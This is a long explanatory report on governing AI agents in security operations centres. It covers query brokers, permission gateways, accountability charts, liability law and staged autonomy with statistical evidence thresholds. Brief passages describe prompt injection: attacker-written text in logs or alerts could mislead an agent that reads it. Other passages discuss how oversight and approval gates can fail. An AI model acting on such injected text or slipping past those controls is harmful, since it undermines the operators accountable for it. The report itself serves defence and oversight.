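The broker records each request from the analyst's first question to her final judgement, including the query, the broker's decision, any approvals and the data retrieved. Managers can then tell whether the AI planned badly, the broker failed to apply a rule or the tool didn't suit the work. These records will contain text that attackers wrote, so the same prompt injection could mislead an agent that audits them later.

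De La Cruz and colleagues published a design and a plan for testing it, but no test results. In the first tests, at least 95% of the queries should match the structure of the available data, every query should have a time limit, and the broker should block every unsafe request that the testers plant. Later stages would use closed cases, simulated attacks, a supervised trial with analysts and limited production use. The researchers also propose removing one safeguard at a time to find out which ones matter.

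Until someone runs these tests, nobody knows how many unsafe queries the broker would stop or how many useful ones it would block. De La Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the broker would have little value if it blocked too much. They also leave out actions such as isolating devices, disabling accounts and purging email, which they say need separate governance. Separating planning from execution should work for deletions too, but they also need a plan for recovering from mistakes.

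### Standards for agent identity

NIST hasn't finished its work on agent identity. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. One of its three possible use cases is agents that analyse security information and recommend or take action. The paper describes this use as riskier because security data is so sensitive. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

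NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that by November the center had published a summary of the comments and was still seeking feedback on the project's scope. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US government departments to use for AI.

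NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but so far NIST has released only an outline for predictive AI.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and other companies all supported the same basics in their submissions, namely unique, verifiable identities for agents, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. Some of these companies sell identity or security products, so they would benefit from such rules, but the cyber agencies recommend much the same.

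A company doesn't have to wait for NIST to finish. According to NIST's August post, existing standards already support short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. These standards include OAuth 2.0, which programs use to obtain limited access to a service, and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. Standards for narrowing authority along a chain of agents are less mature, so for now a company should keep its chains short.

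### When a product can't enforce a grant

A product's permissions may be too broad to enforce a company's written decision rights. Suppose the company's rules let an agent quarantine messages on its own but require it to ask before deleting them. If the mail system has a single "manage messages" permission that covers both quarantine and permanent deletion, an agent with that permission can also delete messages without asking.

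A gateway solves the problem by holding the broad permission itself and offering the agent two narrower functions. Microsoft's interface for searching security data relies on the ThreatHunting.Read.All permission, so the query broker similarly adds its own limits on sources, time and results.

The gateway then becomes a target, since anyone who can edit its rules can authorise any deletion. The company should require two people to approve a rule change and should not let any agent make one. It also has to decide which urgent containment actions should remain available if the gateway fails, and store the rules for those actions elsewhere.

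A gateway can't control an agent that is built into a vendor's product and acts through the vendor's own systems, because the agent's requests never reach the gateway. The customer then depends on the vendor's settings and should test them by withholding an approval and checking that the agent doesn't act.

If the company can't separate the permissions, it can check the agent's work by hand. A daily review may be enough for quarantined messages, but not for permanent deletions. Because "manage messages" allows both, the company should withdraw that permission and have the agent recommend each action for an analyst to carry out. The agent then can't quarantine messages on its own until the company has a gateway or product that can separate the two actions.

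## Who is accountable, and what the law requires

It takes a company seconds to withdraw an agent's permission to delete mail, but a person has to decide to withdraw it and explain to customers why the agent had it. The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The post adds that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences of its work.

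In a hypothetical example, a water company in an EU country uses an outside security provider, which monitors its network with an agent made by a third company. The agent can isolate a server that collects readings from the pumping stations. If it does so by mistake, operators in the control room can't see the water levels and have to send crews to check them. But an intruder who has hijacked the server may reach the pumps if the agent leaves it connected.

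An agent needs a single owner so that nobody can pass a complaint along. The head of security could own this agent and be accountable for it. The head of water operations should approve its access to the pumping server, because her staff would have to work without the readings. The provider's analyst on shift monitors the agent. An internal auditor reviews incidents, since the head of security would otherwise be judging his own choice of agent. Several people need to be able to stop the agent so that one of them is always available, and both the analyst and the control room can do so.

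The NCSC also wants these people to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Many workplaces discourage intervention, because analysts have to explain halting the agent over a false alarm but usually don't have to explain letting it run. The company can correct this by promising not to penalise anyone for a halt ordered in good faith, and keeping that promise the first time a halt turns out to be unnecessary.

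### A RACI chart for isolating a server

A RACI chart, a common management tool, records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each piece of work. The responsible party does the work. The accountable person answers for the result, and each piece of work should have only one. Consulted people give their views beforehand, and informed people hear about the outcome.

"Isolate the pumping server" is too broad for a single row. The head of security and the head of water operations both have a good claim to be accountable for it, so the company has to divide the action into steps.

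| Step | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule for isolating the server | Head of security | Head of water operations | Control room, security provider | Chief executive |
| Isolate the server when the rule applies | Agent | Head of security | Nobody | Control room, analyst |
| Decide whether to isolate it in any other case | Analyst, who gathers the evidence | Operations manager on call | Control room | Head of security |
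| Reconnect the server | Analyst | Operations manager on call | Head of security | Control room |
| Review what happened | Internal auditor | Chief executive | Everyone involved | Board |

The head of security is accountable if the agent isolates the server on weaker evidence than the rule requires, and the head of water operations is accountable if the agent follows the rule and the rule turns out to be wrong. If one row covered the whole action, the two would probably argue after the incident about which of them was accountable.

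The control room gives its views when the company writes the rule. The agent consults nobody when the rule applies, because having to phone the control room at 03:00 would work as an approval gate, whatever its label on the chart.

### Why an agent can't be the accountable party

The agent can be listed in the "responsible" column, which only records who does the work, but the "accountable" column must name a person. That person decides whether the agent keeps its authority, and an agent can't serve as a check on itself, especially if an attacker has hijacked it. An agent also has no job to lose and no money to pay compensation. It can explain what it did, but a person still has to judge whether the explanation is true and make changes in response.

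In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger claimed compensation after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case concerned small sums and a chatbot that only gave advice, but the reasoning would apply with more force to an agent that a company has deliberately allowed to disconnect servers.

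Legislators could one day give agents some form of legal personality, backed by an insurance fund, which might help victims get compensation. Someone would still have to pay into the fund and decide whether the agent should keep its access.

### Staff roles in a security team

De La Cruz and colleagues, who designed the query broker for security searches, assign accountability to seven roles. The chief information security officer or another executive sponsor sets the risk appetite and approves production use. The SOC manager is accountable for analysts' training and when they escalate cases, and the security architect for identities and the scope of access. A detection engineering lead owns the search templates. An AI governance lead controls which tools the agent has and reviews records of its work. The other two roles cover threat intelligence and the data platform.

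They argue that AI adoption lasts better when the work is divided this way, because responsibility then doesn't rest with the model's provider or the analyst alone, but they haven't tested this.

The list covers the NCSC's questions about access and monitoring well, but it names nobody to stop the agent during an incident. The design includes a review board with stop conditions, such as excessive privileges, missing audit logs or no way to roll back a change, but these stop a project from moving to its next stage rather than halt a running agent. The list also leaves out the owners of the affected systems, which is reasonable because the broker only reads data. The water company's agent can disconnect a server, so the company would have to add the head of water operations and someone on duty with the power to halt the agent.

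Dividing accountability among seven leads can also leave nobody accountable for the overall result. Suppose a badly written template, an overly broad permission and an untrained analyst together cause an outage. Each lead answers for one part and can blame the others. The executive sponsor is the natural person to answer for the whole, but De La Cruz and colleagues make that role responsible for approval and funding, not for the outcome of each incident. They do require a RACI chart before production use, and a team could use it to specify who is accountable for the overall outcome.

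### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts. Its manufacturer and operator can't predict what it will do, so they lack the control that would justify blaming them. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close.

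Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning. The model inside a security agent usually stays the same between updates, but the agent's behaviour still varies with what it reads, and attackers write some of that material. The head of security therefore faces much the same uncertainty about how the agent will behave.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

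One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. A SOC could easily have the same fault. If the agent's screen shows "server isolated" as soon as it has sent the command, an analyst may go home while the server is still connected, and the incident report will then record that she failed to verify the isolation.

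The same event can cause both problems. When a company hasn't decided who is accountable for an agent, the person who gave the last approval is the easiest to blame.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a way to keep people responsible without requiring them to operate the machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

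The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The water company wants to stop intruders because it wants to supply safe water. If the agent isolates the pumping server during a flood, when the control room needs the readings most, it follows the rule about intruders but fails to track the reason for it.

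The other condition, *tracing*, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects. An analyst in the loop who clicks "approve" without understanding the pumping server doesn't satisfy this condition. The head of water operations can satisfy it even if she is asleep when the system acts, provided she studied the rule and signed it in the spring.

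This makes the account more useful for cyber defence than a requirement for human approval, because it allows fast action. Its weak point is verification. A company can show that somebody understood and signed a rule, but it is much harder to show that a language model will respond to the right reasons in an untested situation.

### A test for the accountable person

These arguments suggest that a person needs four things before a company can fairly hold them accountable for a decision. Matthias's idea of control requires *information* about the relevant facts and the *power to refuse*, since a person with no alternative hasn't chosen anything. Tracing requires *competence*, because the person has to understand what the system may do. Elish's cases add *time*, because operators who face a failing system and dozens of alarms may have all the information on the panel but no chance to take it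 in.

At 03:00, the provider's analyst has two minutes to decide whether to approve isolating the pumping server. She has the logs and can read them, but she doesn't know how the control room would cope without the server's readings. She can fairly be held accountable for judging that an intruder is present, but not for the decision to cut off the readings. The head of water operations had three weeks to consider a written rule and could have rejected it, so she can fairly be held accountable for the rule if somebody explained to her how the agent might misapply it.

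To have the power to refuse requests, analysts need both a "reject" button and freedom from pressure to approve. If the provider's contract sets a target of approving 95% of requests within a minute, or a manager questions every refusal, analysts will soon learn to approve.

When the named person fails the test, the company can supply what is missing, move the decision to someone else or narrow the agent's authority. Simply leaving their name on the chart would deliberately create a moral crumple zone. In the meantime, accountability moves to whoever designed the arrangement and had the information, time, competence and power to do it better. The test also shouldn't excuse an executive who never asked what the agent could do. That executive could have found out and is accountable for not asking.

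### Replies to the claim that a gap exists

The most practical reply to Matthias is that people rarely need to predict a particular action to be responsible for its risk. Dog owners are held responsible for bites on similar grounds. The head of security can know that an agent with power to isolate every server will sometimes isolate the wrong one, even if he can't know which. He can limit that risk by capping the number of servers the agent may isolate or by excluding the pumping server.

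Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that takes several forms and can adapt to new technologies. Besides blaming someone, people can ask for reasons, demand repairs or require them to change their conduct.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci gave a less reassuring answer in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They divided the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. On this view, closing one gap may leave the others open. For example, a law could make the water company pay for all damage, but residents might never learn why the agent acted.

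Matthias's gap probably remains in cyber defence only as a gap in blame. If everyone took reasonable care and an attacker still found an input that no test had covered, it could be wrong to blame any defender. The accountable person still has to explain the failure, arrange the repairs and decide whether the agent keeps its authority. A company can assign those duties in advance even if it can't predict the agent's behaviour.

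### Vendor, security provider and customer

The water company's agent involves three organisations. The vendor trains or configures the agent and can change it with an update. The security provider operates it and employs the analysts. The water company owns the servers and suffers if they stop. Each could reasonably believe that another is checking whether the agent still behaves as it did in the trial.

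Most organisations buy their AI, so purchasing decisions are among the most important points of control, according to techUK (2026), a British trade association. It argues that buyers should settle earlier than they do now who will be liable and accountable after deployment. It also wants clarity about who approves changes and who decides whether more autonomy is justified.

The contract should therefore cover what happens after the sale. The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, since a new model may produce different results from the same evidence. The provider should state which of its staff may approve an isolation and how quickly they will answer. The water company should keep the right to halt the agent directly and to receive the logs without the provider's permission.

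A contract can shift losses from one party to the other, but usually only up to a limit. Suppose the provider charges 200,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, and a wrongful isolation costs the water company 3 million. The company bears 2.8 million of the loss even if the provider was entirely at fault. Its customers and regulator will also take their questions to the company, because they have no contract with the provider.

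The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 led to a dispute of this kind. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights, put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a court in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers without permission. A customer that wants to control when its defensive software changes should therefore put the limits in writing.

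EU law is also making it easier for individuals to sue software makers. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. The water company could not use it to recover lost revenue, so the contract still matters most between businesses.

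### Cyber Shield

The UK's planned Cyber Shield would raise these questions on a national scale. GCHQ wants it to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The plan relies on federated agents. These would work together across different organisations while acting under their owners' control and authority, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

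Published accounts differ on who would control the agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) reports that they could run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations. Infosecurity Magazine describes national operations under the control of those organisations. If the agents acted for the UK, an official could order a block across the country, whereas an organisation with authority over the agents could presumably decline.

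Suppose an electricity company's agent reports a malicious web domain, and a British water company's agent blocks it within seconds. The domain belongs to a supplier of treatment chemicals, whose website had been briefly hijacked by criminals, and the water company's orders stop going through. The water company should answer for the block if it was free to ignore the report. If a government body required the block, that body should answer for it, because the water company could not refuse. The electricity company answers only for the quality of its report.

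Computer Weekly reports that owners, government bodies or regulators would set the agents' limits. The published plans don't establish whose limit would prevail if those limits conflict. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio has called for more detail on how the programme will manage identity and governance. Any list of accountable officials will also need regular updates. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the department behind the project has already merged into a new one, so a list from July would be out of date.

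### Acting on other people's systems

An agent's owner can authorise it to act only on systems that the owner controls. If the attack on the water company comes through a hijacked server at a university, the agent may block traffic from that server, but it may not log in to the server and delete the attacker's files. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the US make unauthorised access a crime, and neither has a general exception for victims who strike back.

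Reading data is the safest thing an agent does on its owner's network, but reading without permission on somebody else's server may itself be an offence. An agent that finds the attacker's password in a log and uses it to look around such a server could therefore expose its owner to prosecution, even if it alters nothing. The grant should name the networks where the agent may act, and the gateway should block actions anywhere else.

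Permission can come from the other system's owner or from a court. The water company can authorise its provider in writing to isolate its servers, but it can't give permission on the university's behalf. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court's authorisation and then removed attackers' access tools from hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange servers in the US whose owners hadn't done so. If Cyber Shield's agents are ever to repair the systems of organisations outside the scheme, the government will need a comparable legal basis.

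### What the main laws leave with people

The main laws in this area require people to oversee certain systems, be accountable for security as a whole, and make certain decisions about individuals and disclosure. None of them forbids an agent from isolating a server without human approval.

| Law | Whom it covers | Decisions it leaves with people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Whether to disregard, override or stop the system |
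| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health | Approving security measures and overseeing them |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Approving the framework for technology risk and assigning roles |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about individuals | Reviewing significant automated decisions, and making them where no exception applies |
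| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule | Companies with publicly traded securities | Whether an incident is material, and what to tell investors |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

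These duties come close to the test of information, time, competence and the power to refuse, but neither article mentions time. The articles also don't require a person to approve every action. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match, but it has little to do with defending networks.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but that part of the list doesn't include hospitals.

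Most security tools should fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a tool that monitors an energy grid's network and alerts security staff. The Commission doesn't consider this tool high-risk, and notes that it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. The page relies on draft guidelines, so the details may change.

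The water company's agent is a harder case because it can disconnect the pumping server. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, which favours the exemption, but it isn't independent of operations as the Commission's example is. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the Omnibus has rewritten the relevant article. Under the new definition, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A wrongful isolation that left engineers unable to see a contaminated tank might meet the second part.

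The explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) supports a narrower reading. It ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose and describes the change as a way to avoid classifying too many systems as high-risk. The exemption probably covers an agent that only does security work, but the company shouldn't assume so if the same product also helps to run the pumps. The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in a grid's data to support shutdown decisions. A company in doubt could meet Articles 14 and 26 anyway, since a careful SOC would want most of what they require.

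Annex III also lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. This may include an agent that scores staff to find a malicious insider, even though its purpose is security.

Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's risk level. The Omnibus softened this duty, which had required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

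### Boards under NIS2 and DORA

The NIS2 Directive makes an organisation's management responsible for its cyber security. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve the organisation's security measures, oversee their implementation and take training. National law must also allow them to be held liable for breaches of the directive's security requirements. Each member state applies NIS2 through its own legislation, so penalties and procedures vary.

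The water company's board doesn't have to approve every permission the company gives its agent. But it would be hard to argue that the board had overseen the company's security if it didn't know the agent could cut the control room off from the pumps. The head of security should tell the board about that power explicitly, not leave it in an appendix. NIS2 also covers managed security providers directly, so the water company's provider has its own duties, which don't replace the company's.

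DORA, which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025, is more explicit. A firm's management body is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk and must set clear roles for all technology functions. A firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, so a bank can't excuse a failure to meet them by saying that a vendor's agent made the decision.

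Article 9 of DORA also expressly allows a firm's network arrangements to include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyber attack. The wording does not exclude AI agents, although the legislators were probably thinking of conventional tools. A bank's board can therefore approve automatic isolation in advance, provided it accepts responsibility for the result.

### Decisions about individuals

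Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It would very likely apply if an agent identified an engineer as a malicious insider and the company's systems automatically suspended him without pay. Locking an employee's account for an hour probably has too small an effect to qualify, and isolating a server isn't a decision about a person.

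The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For a suspension, it would be simpler to have a manager decide after reading the evidence.

The manager must have a real part in the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders drew on strongly to accept or refuse customers. By the same reasoning, an agent's insider-threat score could count as an automated decision if managers almost always follow it.

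The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept safeguards, including human intervention. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU article in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before relying on it.

### Disclosure rules and the moment of awareness

An SEC rule adopted in July 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay. It must also describe each year how its board oversees cyber risk and which managers handle it. An agent can estimate how many records an intruder copied, but the executives who answer for the disclosure should judge whether investors would consider the incident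 important.

Executives may be personally accountable for how they report a breach. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after he hid a data breach. The case concerned deliberate concealment, so it shouldn't worry an executive who makes an honest mistake in a disclosure. But it shows why a company shouldn't let an AI agent decide what to leave out of a report.

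NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of an organisation becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The GDPR generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires reports within 72 hours of a serious incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect.

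Using an agent makes it harder to determine when an organisation became aware of an incident. If the water company's agent confirms an intrusion at 02:00 on Saturday and nobody reads its report until Monday morning, a regulator could argue that the 24-hour notification deadline passed on Sunday. The company could reply that only people can be aware, but it would have to explain why it let the agent disconnect its pumping server but did not instruct it to wake anyone. The agent should call the person who decides on notification as soon as it finds evidence of a serious incident, and record the time of the call.

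## Recording, widening and withdrawing an agent's authority

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent had permission to do as well as what it did. If nobody recorded its permissions, they have to work them out from software settings, old instructions and the memory of whoever set the agent up. A written record also gives people something definite to revise when circumstances change. An agent that needed approval for every isolation in spring may be ready for more authority by autumn, or its vendor may have replaced the model.

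### What the record contains

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. It uses the levels L0 to L4 and the five classes of action (read, write, send, spend and delete). One column identifies the workflow, and the other five each record a decision. The matrix's sample row for isolating computers, with invented values, looks like this when turned on its side:

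| Column | What it records | Entry for isolating computers |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The work and the event that starts it | Endpoint isolation, started by a detection |
| Autonomy | A level for each class of action | Read at L4; write, meaning isolation, at L2 |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the agent's actions | SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | Who approves, overrides or reverses an action | An analyst approves each isolation; the response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
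| Residual risk | The harm that can still happen, and the safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business depends on, so each isolation pages the on-call lead and the help desk can release a machine in minutes |
| Reevaluation | Events that reopen the decision, and the expiry date | Two false isolations in a quarter keep isolation at L2 or return it there; a quarter of accurate isolations is grounds for L3; default expiry date |

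If the agent qualifies for L3, it may isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own. The company therefore sets this limit during a quiet month, before the agent has to respond to an incident at 03:00.

The row lists two people under accountability who could disagree about a promotion, so the company should specify that only the SOC manager decides on grants. It describes the harm of a wrong isolation but not the harm of waiting for approval, which is the main reason to give the agent more freedom. A team could add the harm of waiting and the model version the agent was using when it earned the grant. An intruder who read the finished table would learn exactly what the agent does without asking, so the company needs to restrict access to it.

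Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a simpler scheme that lists small, reversible actions that may run at machine speed, each with a named approver and a documented way to undo it. Any other action still needs human approval. An analyst can read the list quickly during an incident, and a small team could write one in an afternoon. But the matrix has no intermediate level of authority for an agent whose reliability is still being tested.

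Both matrices are practitioners' proposals that draw on established methods, such as setting expiry dates for security exceptions and gradually reducing supervision of trainee doctors. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether teams that use either matrix have fewer harmful mistakes, or respond faster, than teams that don't.

### How many teams have a policy

Many security teams have no written rules for AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. The question was about generative AI in general, so a strict policy might forbid analysts to paste customer data into a chatbot but not cover whether an agent may disable accounts. The share of teams with written decision rights for agents is therefore unknown, and probably well below 41%.

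The survey had 536 respondents, all from organisations that were using AI or planning to. SANS Institute (2026), the training organisation that ran it, lists 14 sponsors, several of which sell AI security products. Other surveys suggest similar results. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and risk managers, reports in *The AI Security Gap* that 38% of organisations had a formal and comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow.

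Few teams have yet given AI much independence. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, reported in *Cybersecurity Operations*, 14% of security professionals let AI take some corrective actions by itself, and 70% let it act only with human approval. Most teams could therefore still write their rules before they have to withdraw authority an agent already uses.

### Widening authority in steps

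A cautious team starts with shadow running, in which the agent receives the same alerts as the analysts and records what it would do, but none of its decisions takes effect. Analysts should reach their own verdicts before they see the agent's. Bromiley found that 41% of practitioners ran AI analyses in parallel with their existing systems.

Shadow running tests the agent's judgement but not the consequences of its actions. It can show that the agent would have isolated a laptop at a nurses' station, but not how the ward would have coped. Supervised action at L2 adds that information because approved isolations are carried out. The team should count the proposals that analysts refuse as well as the isolations that turn out to be wrong. If it counts only completed isolations, the agent will appear to make no mistakes whenever a careful analyst stops all its bad proposals.

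At L3 the agent acts alone within limits. The company can widen those limits gradually, for example by raising the cap from one workstation per incident to five, and by extending the agent's hours from office hours to include nights. Each step should have its own evidence. A good record on laptops is a reason to raise the cap on laptops, but not to let the agent act on servers.

De La Cruz and colleagues propose five stages for their query broker, with a management decision after each. Stage 0 uses synthetic data. Stage 1 tests approved search templates in an environment with no live security data. Stage 2 is a pilot on limited live data, with analysts watching and no automated response. In stage 3, trained analysts use the broker in production under a budget. In stage 4, coding agents can propose changes to the templates and tests, and people review those changes before they take effect.

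The paper calls stage 2 "shadow mode", but it is closer to supervised advice because analysts see and use the results. The paper's most useful rule is that each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Tests on synthetic data can justify a pilot, but they can't justify cutting staff or letting the system respond to attacks. After stage 3, managers can decide to go back a stage. Since the broker only reads data, a team that wants an agent to isolate machines would need further stages.

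Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) goes further and sets numerical conditions. The framework, by Josh Woodruff, gives agents job titles. An Intern may only read and report. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out after a person approves, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal runs a whole area of work and refers only unusual cases. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before each promotion. It also has to pass five gates:

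- *Performance.* Accuracy must exceed 95% for promotion to Senior and 99% for Principal.
- *Security.* The checks grow stricter with each level, but the framework requires adversarial testing only for Principal.
- *Business value.* The team must show a measurable benefit.
- *Incident record.* The agent must have had no critical incidents at its current level.
- *Sign-off.* The technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team joins them for Senior, and a risk committee for Principal.

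A security agent needs adversarial testing sooner than the framework requires, because a Senior agent already acts without approval and reads text that attackers wrote. The performance gate is also flawed because it measures a Junior agent's accuracy by how often people accept its recommendations. A tired analyst who approves everything would therefore help the agent qualify for a level where it acts without approval. The fake requests that test reviewers' attention would help, since a high acceptance rate means little unless reviewers refuse the fakes.

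The framework's one practical example is an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an over-privileged automation. The team's agent spent two weeks as an Intern and was then promoted to Junior, where people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account doesn't give the number of recommendations, and it ends before the agent acts alone, so it offers no evidence about the riskiest promotions.

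The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit launched by the Cloud Security Alliance, announced an agreement to take over stewardship of the framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) then made it part of the alliance's wider plan for governing agents. This support may lead more organisations to use the framework, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are sound.

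### What a clean record proves

The sample row allows promotion after a quarter of accurate isolations. How much that proves depends on how many isolations there were.

Suppose the agent has the same chance e of making a mistake each time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets through n isolations without one is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

Statisticians often ask how high e could be before a clean record would become very unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5%. This value of e is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and it solves:

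(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

When e is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Forty isolations without an error therefore give an upper bound of about 3/40, or 7.5%. The exact figure is 7.2%.

| Actions without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Forty isolations are too few to distinguish an agent that is never wrong from one that is wrong 7% of the time, so the bound is not an estimate of how often this agent is wrong. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 isolations without a mistake, or about 475 with one mistake.

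The Agentic Trust Framework, as the Cloud Security Alliance presents it, sets a minimum time at each level but no minimum number of actions. An agent could therefore meet the 99% accuracy threshold for Principal with too few actions to show that it is that reliable. If it makes five isolations a week for eight weeks and all 40 are correct, its measured accuracy is 100%. To show statistically that it is right more than 99% of the time, it would need about 38 isolations a week over the same eight weeks, all of them correct.

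A team doesn't always need such a low error rate. With the earlier invented costs for an ordinary laptop, isolating at once makes sense even when most detections are wrong. Forty clean isolations are ample evidence for granting that authority, provided that the cap prevents one fault from spreading. For the hospital's medication server, isolating at once made sense only if the agent was wrong less than 20% of the time. Fourteen clean isolations would show that, but they would have to be on such servers, where isolations are rare.

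Forty isolations may also be fewer than forty independent trials. If they came from three outbreaks, and the agent isolated every machine that ran the same script, it made only about three independent judgements. After three successes, the upper bound on its error rate is 63%. The record should therefore count incidents as well as machines.

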